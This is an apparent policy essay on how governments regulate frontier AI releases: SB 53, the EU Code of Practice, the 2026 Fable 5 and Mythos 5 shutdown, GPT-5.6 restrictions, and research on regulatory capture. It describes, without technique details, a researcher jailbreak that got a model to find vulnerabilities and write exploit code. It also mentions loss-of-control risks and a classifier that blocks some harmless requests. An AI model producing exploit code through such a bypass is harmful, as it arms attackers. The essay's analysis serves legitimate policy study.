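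Companies would have some reason to be open, because cooperation could earn them lighter oversight. But Wills also lists several ways supervision can go wrong. Supervisors may make arbitrary decisions, grow too deferential to an industry that pays far better than the government, or block useful products out of excessive zeal. Companies may be unsure what they have to do. Hackers may target the supervisors to steal the companies' secrets.

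A supervisor who can delay any release has much the same power as the agency director in the example of case-by-case discretion, except that the developer has a published standard to argue from. If that standard requires only that risk be "acceptable", it may give the developer little protection.

Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore sets three conditions for using supervision: no other approach to regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three.

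The first condition is demanding, and whether it is met seems to depend on the duty. Officials hardly need discretion over incident reporting, where a fixed deadline works well enough. But the alternatives to discretion look worse for judging whether safeguards are adequate. Compute thresholds already miss some of the most capable models, and Wills doubts that lawsuits can deal well with society-wide harm. The third condition depends on whether governments can recruit enough people who understand the technology. Judging by the AI Office's figures, this is the weakest part of the case.

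### "Trust but verify"

California has adopted a milder version of the idea. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of academics to advise on what should replace it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summed up the group's advice as "trust but verify": the state should draw on the companies' expertise in making models safe, but have independent ways to check their claims. The group found the industry opaque in several key areas and recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after release.

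Ziosi and colleagues defend the approach because lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may expose the public to serious harm. A law that makes companies disclose how they manage risk at least produces the evidence needed for a better law later. Schuett and colleagues similarly advise starting with broad requirements and tightening them with experience, but the disclosure approach requires less of officials because employees and outside testers can do some of the verifying. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California group and helped to write the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic.

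### How SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable

The California Legislature did not specify how safe a frontier model must be. In SB 53 it required each large developer to write down its own approach to catastrophic risk, and then made the developer legally answerable for following it. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone build a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control. The law works in stages:

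1. The developer publishes a safety framework covering ten topics. They include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of model weights, the learned numbers that someone could steal to copy the model.
2. It reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
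3. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
4. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are confidential.
5. It reports critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. The 24-hour warning of an imminent danger goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police.

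A developer breaks the law if it fails to publish required documents, fails to make required reports, or departs from its own framework. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for biological risks, and the company releases one without the test. The state can penalise the company for breaking that promise, even though no Californian statute requires every developer to run the test.

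Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold. The California Legislature earlier considered a maximum of $10 million.

The Attorney General will often depend on insiders to learn of a breach. According to the official digest, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who wins a lawsuit over a breach of these protections can recover attorney's fees. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, so contractors have no such protection.

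The definition of an incident includes theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose best model was stolen by a foreign intelligence service might not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days. Bommasani and colleagues noted that in June 2025, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that also included annual third-party audits, which SB 53 does not require.

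### The EU's duties and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply whatever a company has promised. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. By the time Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 companies had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had refused to sign, but it is still subject to the Act.

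A provider must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. If it has signed the Code, it also writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will identify, assess and reduce risks such as loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must send the framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. By the time the model goes on the market, the provider must normally submit a report on that model, with the evaluation results and the safeguards it has adopted. A provider acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days to submit the report.

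The Code largely lets companies choose the measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", but they have to justify their choices. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement, the Code lists possible safeguards, such as methods of identifying an agent or monitoring incidents, but requires none of them. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that this flexibility may help the Code keep up with the technology, but expect companies to interpret it in different ways and officials to find it harder to enforce.

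Providers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require a provider to correct a breach, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines. A company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion can be fined up to 3% of it, or $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a risk, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. Individuals cannot sue under the Act, so enforcement against frontier developers depends almost entirely on the AI Office.

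### Will companies write vague promises?

The weakness of holding a company to its own words is that the company chooses them. A promise that an independent laboratory will spend three weeks testing each model is easy to break, and the breach is easy to prosecute. Both are harder with a promise to "consult external experts where appropriate". Any competent lawyer would advise a developer to publish the vaguer promise, and a developer that ignored the advice would run a greater legal risk than its less careful competitors. The law that makes frameworks binding could therefore make them vaguer over time.

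Defenders can answer first that the law limits how little a company may write. A Californian framework that left out one of the ten topics would not comply, and the Attorney General could argue that a sentence with no content does not describe an approach. This probably rules out the emptiest documents. It does little about weak ones, because SB 53 requires a company to describe its safeguards and follow the description, but sets no minimum level of safety. A weak framework protects a company less in the EU, because the company could follow it and still fail in its duty under the Act to reduce systemic risk.

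Outside assessment would also help. An auditor who must certify that a company kept its promises will quickly find any that nobody could check, and can say so publicly. Amendments in the California Assembly would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. But the final law dropped this requirement, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Large developers must now only describe their approach to using third parties and report the extent to which they used them. Even the proposed audits would have measured compliance with a company's own protocol, so a company with a weak protocol could have passed.

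Pressure from supervisors is the most promising remedy, because an official who reads "where appropriate" in a company's framework can ask when that would be, then check a month later what the company did. The AI Office can do this and can threaten a formal order or a fine. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to make a developer rewrite its framework. California's version of "trust but verify" therefore relies more on trust than on verification, and Ziosi and colleagues agree that the state needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

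Supervisors could go further and turn the best promise any company has made into a minimum for all of them, which is roughly how Schuett and colleagues expect principles to become rules. A developer might welcome a rule that forced its competitors to match a safeguard it already had, but it would hesitate to promise an expensive new one if it expected officials to make it permanent. Wills's proposal of lighter oversight for cooperative companies could reduce that reluctance, provided that supervisors reward companies for the quality of their safeguards rather than for being pleasant to deal with.

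## The case for deciding each release individually

Supervisors usually take months to improve a developer's practices. On 12 June 2026, US officials thought they had a problem that couldn't wait that long. Researchers at another company had found a way round the safeguards on a model that Anthropic had put on sale three days earlier. People who favour case-by-case discretion expect more situations like this, and want someone in government to be free to decide each one on the facts about the model.

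Dangerous abilities can appear with little warning. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A legislator setting a threshold for hacking ability in 2024 would have had to guess at such a model. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, recalls in an essay of the same title that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic foresaw that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not exactly how these risks would appear or how best to test for them. A law written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers.

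The risk also depends on a model's safeguards and who can use it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released together on 9 June, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. A compute threshold would cover both or neither. An official who reviews each release can consider the safeguards and the customers, and might, for example, let power companies use a model a month before everyone else.

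A government may have to keep some of its evidence secret, because the best proof that a model is dangerous may be a working attack on its safeguards, and publishing that attack to justify a decision would give it to criminals. Published criteria could also help attackers by showing them which abilities officials test for and which they overlook. This is a better argument for hiding the test questions than for hiding the criteria. Exam boards publish the syllabus but keep their papers secret. Similarly, a government could announce that it will block any model that lets a novice break into a power grid, while keeping its tests for that ability secret.

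A fixed waiting period would also be too long for some models and too short for others. Suppose each day of delay costs a developer and its users $20 million, so a 15-day review costs $300 million (all figures here are invented). If a model has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, and the review is worthwhile if it has at least a 30% chance of preventing the damage. If the model's chance of causing that damage is only 0.1%, the expected damage is $50 million, and even a perfect review costs more than it saves. An official who could estimate these chances would delay the first model and allow the second to be released immediately. In practice the estimates would be very rough, and officials who fear blame for a disaster have a motive to overestimate the risk.

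Tying checks to a release creates timing problems even for a well-informed official. Helen Toner, who co-organised the 2023 workshops on frontier AI regulation, told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that there will be great pressure to finish such checks quickly and that they could easily be rushed. A company can also misuse a model internally, or have it stolen, before releasing it. Toner would prefer officials to assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter.

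### Approval under published criteria

A government can decide on each product individually and still hold its officials to published criteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this with new medicines. A manufacturer must run trials that meet known requirements, and the agency then decides whether to approve that drug. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, and Carson Ezell considered a similar system for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under what they call approval regulation, a product must go through a minimum of experiments, and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results.

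Carpenter and Ezell thought that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, risks may spread from one system to another, and many companies may be involved in building and deploying a system. Fable 5 shows why the product is hard to define. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but Anthropic can change Fable's classifiers overnight, and a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new application. Carpenter and Ezell expected better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to help with some of these problems.

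The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed and wrong for AI. But it accepts that the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and that a licensing system created by Congress would require officials to publish their reasons and let companies contest them. Under open-ended discretion, officials don't have to do any of this. A developer whose release is refused may not know what to fix, and its competitors learn nothing about what the government will accept.

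Developers disagree about whether the government should be able to block releases. Amodei called for this power on 10 June, comparing AI models to aircraft that need certification before they fly. The duties in Anthropic's proposal would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Qualified outsiders would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. The proposal would pair this authority with "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards against overbroad discretion, and Amodei wants protection against political favouritism.

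OpenAI had published a different plan eight days earlier. It wanted to build a permanent federal institution for evaluating frontier models out of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to longform.social, developers would remain responsible for release decisions, and a shortage of government staff should not delay them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised the plan for covering the pre-emption of state law in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the system would depend on. Those details would matter even more under Anthropic's proposal, because "unacceptable" risk is a standard, and officials who could stop a release would need good evidence to apply it fairly.

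### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

Anthropic itself made the first decision to restrict a Mythos model. When it launched Mythos Preview in early April, it said the model was too dangerous to release publicly, as Semafor reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, only a few dozen security firms, large technology companies and government bodies could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

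President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting other officials. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

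- ask the government whether a model in development qualifies;
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may itself be weeks before the public release. Several accounts mistakenly count them back from the public release. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

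Even if the classified benchmark is a bright-line rule, with any model above a set score qualifying, developers cannot look up that score. They have to ask, and officials share their assessments "as appropriate". The order covers only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous solely because it could help to make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes further gaps that could arise if major developers declined to take part, the criteria turned out to be narrow, or reviewers had too little time to find the risks.

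### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report after the release.

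At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, wherever that person was and even if they worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's reporting in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

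Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, with which it can tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the AI letter was unusual. Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The regulation names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. A legal technology company with staff in Canada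 sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, disputed the danger. The company had seen the technique identify a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a flaw of this size would essentially stop all frontier releases. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

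On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. After evaluating the risk of diversion and finding the safeguards appropriate, he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). An Anthropic statement quoted by Mayer Brown says these organisations were in the US and operate and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. The government therefore cleared the version with fewer safeguards first, which makes some sense if it worried mainly about who would use the model.

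Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had worked with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, staff for joint research and a "significant" amount of computing power.

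### GPT-5.6

By then officials had begun to intervene before models were released. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 25 June 2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a limited preview with about 20 companies on 26 June and gave the government their names.

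OpenAI judged under its own safety framework that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was below its critical threshold for cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Yet OpenAI conceded in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used". It gave this as a reason for the phased release, and the reasoning is close to the argument for looking at each release individually. OpenAI also said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders. Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers", as teiss reported in *OpenAI defers public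 rollout of GPT-5.6*.

Officials published no explanation for the restriction, so it's hard to tell how closely it matched the risk. It applied to all three versions of GPT-5.6, although OpenAI described the middle one, Terra, as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. A decision tailored to each model might have exempted Terra. But OpenAI also reported strong gains in hacking skill for all three when it gave them more time to reason, so officials may have had grounds for restricting the whole series.

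The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on about 8 July, and OpenAI released it that week.

| Model | Restriction | Partial access | Clearance for general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Export controls, 12 June | 26 June, listed US organisations | None sought; controls withdrawn 30 June |
| Fable 5 | Export controls, 12 June | None | 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Request from the White House, reported 25 June | 26 June, about 20 companies | Reported 8 July |

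### A framework the public cannot read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. An official confirmed this to CBS News on 3 August but gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, staff from leading technology companies reviewed it at the White House. By September, a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published, partly because the largest companies had seen terms that most open-source developers had not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

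Citing three people familiar with the framework, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that it exempts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models were less capable than the best American ones, so the exemption probably posed little immediate danger. It also spared small developers a process built for large companies. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because it ran the model on computers it controlled. If an open-weight model ever reaches the level that worried officials in June, they will be able to stop it only before its release, and under the reported exemption they would lose that chance.

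The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who could read it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders have therefore had no published criteria for judging what officials did or did not do about releases since August. Lutnick withdrew the June controls because of a new assessment of the two models, but did not give up the power to impose them. As of December 2026, no federal statute sets out when the government may block a frontier model, and a developer that ignored a White House request would risk another letter.

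### Were the June decisions arbitrary?

Cato mainly objects that nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It thinks the informal process was in some ways worse than formal licensing because it left no record that anyone could trace or dispute. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, takes a similar view. It calls the framework voluntary "in name only" because OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's product. It also warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other.

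Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) focuses more on volatility. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it within days. Shutting out allied governments and their safety institutes also left fewer experts able to study the model. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

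The administration had reason to fear that an advanced hacking tool could end up with a foreign intelligence service. Mayer Brown, which doubted much of the legal argument, thought this fear had a basis in the public record. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back. The official also said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks, as Transformer recounts in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Even the Center for American Progress allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

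Defenders of discretion can also point out that the government changed course quickly. It allowed partial access after 14 days and lifted all restrictions after 18, much faster than Congress could have repealed a mistaken statute. The GPT-5.6 review was less disruptive than the order against Anthropic because it came before ordinary customers had started to rely on the model. Defenders would hope to see officials learn in roughly this way.

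But the speed is hard to interpret without the government's findings. Anthropic tested the case in which Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, and found that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the shutdown blocked a capability that people could already get from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, although it also says that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government has not published any evidence of a worse danger.

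The two explanations for the shutdown also call for different remedies. If the trouble was Amazon's jailbreak, a better classifier would solve it. If the government needed time to protect its own systems, a better classifier wouldn't help and Anthropic could only wait. A company facing both explanations can't know what would end the ban, which seems to me the strongest evidence for Cato's charge.

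Secrecy doesn't fully excuse the silence either. Anthropic described the flaw in general terms and published its comparison with other models without giving readers a usable attack, and Commerce could have done the same. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that none was required. A brief halt on 12 June is fairly easy to defend, since officials had just received a worrying report about a model already on sale, but keeping Fable 5 off the market for another two weeks without a written finding is harder to defend. The missing criteria don't prove a bad motive, but they make one hard to rule out, especially as the Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

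### Bills that would put the power under law

Cato and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to replace this arrangement with a statute. Cato asks for clear criteria limited to significant risks and checks on the regulators. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, as long as the government had to disclose the restriction and courts could review it. Congress might also be able to override it. The Center describes two bills introduced by August, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

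Other proposals cover parts of the problem. The Congressional Research Service mentions a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that outlines security testing and transparency for frontier models. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce control remote use of technology already subject to export rules. Mayer Brown reads that bill as a sign that legislators thought Commerce lacked the power it claimed in June. Passing the bill would strengthen the legal basis for a similar letter, but export law mainly aims to keep technology from foreign adversaries and offers little help in judging whether a model is safe enough for the public at home.

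A statute could keep the speed and secrecy that supporters of discretion value. For example, it might let officials stop a release immediately for 14 days and show any secret evidence to a judge in private. To extend the ban, they would have to make a written finding under a published criterion. On that timetable, Commerce would have had to justify the ban on Fable 5 by 26 June or let it lapse.

Legislators would still have to write the criterion. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft one for jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on the first factor. Officials would have to test that claim themselves before relying on it, because the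 scale would be used to judge the models of the companies drafting it.

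## Do regulated firms capture the officials who oversee them?

The people who know most about a regulated product usually work for the firm that makes it, so officials have to learn from the firms they are meant to restrain. The same problem arises when companies that sell AI models draft the scale for judging jailbreaks. Supporters and opponents of bright-line rules both worry about this, but they disagree about where a company's influence does the most damage. Supporters expect it wherever an official has discretion, because a company that needs approval for each release will lobby the official each time, mostly in private. Opponents reply that companies would put the same effort into the drafting of the rule, where their influence would last until someone amended it instead of affecting a single model.

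Opponents can point to California's SB 53, which lost its mandatory audits and nine-tenths of its maximum penalty before it passed. Both changes suited developers, but legislators may have had good reasons for them. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Proving both parts is hard, so researchers have mostly looked for situations where they could measure one part well.

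### Why the theory favours giving officials less freedom

The economist George Stigler started the modern debate with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because only a government can keep competitors out by law. A rule that adds a dollar a year to everyone's bills may be worth millions to a few firms. Those firms will pay for lobbyists, while few customers will fight over a dollar. In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks and lower limits where trucks competed directly with the railways. A weight limit is a bright-line rule, so this evidence suggests that precise rules are also open to capture.

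In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole use the threat of capture to argue about how much freedom officials should have. In their model, a legislature pays a monopoly for a service but can't tell whether the firm's costs are high because the work is hard or because the firm is inefficient. It relies on an agency that sometimes finds evidence that the work is easy. If the agency hides the evidence, the firm keeps collecting a price meant for hard work and can share some of the gain with the officials, perhaps by giving them well-paid jobs later. The legislature can outbid the firm by rewarding officials for reporting what they find. It can also make the firm's payment depend less on the agency's report, so that the firm gains less if the agency hides evidence.

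The same reasoning applies to the release of an AI model. Suppose each day of delay costs a developer $20 million, and an official who finds a flaw can impose a 15-day delay (all figures here are invented). The official's silence is then worth $300 million to the developer. Favours are an inefficient way to pay people, so suppose each dollar the developer spends on them is worth only one cent to the official. The official could still gain up to $3 million by keeping quiet, and the government would have to offer at least as much for an honest report. If the law lets the official choose only between 10 and 12 days of delay, silence is worth $40 million to the developer and the official's potential gain falls to $400,000. If every model waits 11 days whatever the official finds, the developer has no reason to pay for silence.

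But under a fixed wait, the official cannot use what they know to release a harmless model sooner or to hold back a dangerous one after the 11 days. The theory therefore favours giving officials less freedom only where capture would do more harm than losing the use of their knowledge. Laffont and Tirole also assumed that the legislature serves the public. If companies have captured the legislature too, taking power away from officials only transfers it to legislators who are also captured.

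### The same bank under two examiners

Capture is hard to measure partly because firms differ. If one supervisor gives better ratings than another, it may oversee better firms. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks. Under US banking law, the two have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks since the mid-1990s, usually switching every 12 months, or every 18 at smaller banks. The schedule doesn't depend on how the bank is doing. Both sets of examiners apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5, so a consistent gap between their ratings must come from the examiners.

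There was a large gap between 1996 and 2010, according to a 2013 draft in which Agarwal and colleagues broke down the changes in ratings:

| Change in a bank's rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners were tougher on all six parts of the rating, which include capital, earnings and the quality of the bank's loans. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners probably have the most room for judgement. This is roughly what supporters of rules would expect, though there was also a gap in the parts that rely more on numbers.

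Leniency seems to have done harm. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed, and troubled banks in those states sold their assets at steeper discounts. At individual banks, a history of much more lenient state ratings predicted later distress. This last finding is a little circular because distress was measured by a rating of 4 or 5, but bank failures don't depend on an examiner's opinion. Agarwal and colleagues warned that it would take further assumptions to show that leniency caused the harm. They found no sign that tougher federal examiners slowed the growth of lending.

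In a 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues thought that capture by industry could explain some of the state examiners' leniency, but by the 2013 draft they found no support for corruption, including leniency in the hope of a job at a bank. State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, and in states that spent less on training or had fewer experienced staff. They were tougher in states where more examiners later found work in finance, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trading leniency for jobs.

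These results don't entirely rule out capture. State supervisors charge fees that rise with a bank's assets, and they were more lenient towards larger banks. The fees could explain this, but so could the number of jobs at large banks or the difficulty of understanding them. An examiner who goes easy on a bank to protect local jobs may also have heard about those jobs from the bank. Most of the banks were small, with average assets of $95 million to $160 million in 1996, and had far less political weight than a frontier developer.

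The study can't show what would happen under a rule that left examiners no discretion, because the federal and state examiners both had plenty. It does suggest that governments can limit leniency by having supervisors overlap. Before the rotation began, federal and state examiners both oversaw these banks in every cycle. Once they started taking turns, the banks' ratings became more lenient than those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Letting firms choose a supervisor is riskier. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a different federal supervisor in 2007, after its previous one began scrutinizing its property appraisals more closely. AI developers could do much the same if the law let them choose their own evaluator.

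### Lobbying and penalties

*Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) looked more directly at attempts to influence officials. Using data on all US commercial and savings banks, it found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. If regulators acted against 10 in every 100 banks that didn't lobby (an invented rate), they would act against only five or six in every 100 similar banks that did.

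Lobbying can reduce enforcement without capturing regulators. A well-run bank may be more eager to explain itself, which may let officials spend their limited time on worse cases. Lambert's other results make this explanation less likely, because the banks that lobbied were riskier than the others and performed worse. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, capture fits the results better, but information may still have played some part. To separate the effect of lobbying from the character of the banks that lobby, Lambert used instrumental variables, which are outside influences on whether a bank lobbies. The method works only if those influences have no other effect on enforcement. The study also does not show whether lobbyists persuaded the regulators themselves or politicians who then pressured them.

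### When officials leave for industry

People who worry about capture often point to officials who leave to work for the industry they oversaw. An official who wants such a job could go easy on a future employer. But firms may also hire officials for their skill, and an ambitious official can show that skill by being tough.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested the two accounts on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers judged how hard each lawyer had pushed by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief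 executive personally.

SEC lawyers who left for law firms had won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, and did no worse on the other two measures. The toughest were those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC, where favours should have been most valuable. Lawyers whose new firm was in the top quarter for such work had won 28% more in damages than those whose firm did a middling amount, and the SEC was also more likely to charge the chief executive in their cases. Some of this may reflect ability, since the best lawyers could be both tougher and more employable. But ability alone would make all the leavers look tough, and the effect was concentrated among those who joined the specialist firms.

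Some results fit favour-trading better. Lawyers bound for specialist firms were weaker on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined a firm with many former SEC staff. The study also covers cases only after the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer would do best to drop the case early, and the SEC doesn't publish the names of people it investigated but never charged. The researchers tested this indirectly by looking at cases in the news, which are harder to drop quietly, and found no difference. They couldn't study rule-writing or the SEC's leaders. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still called the research on SEC staff moves inconclusive.

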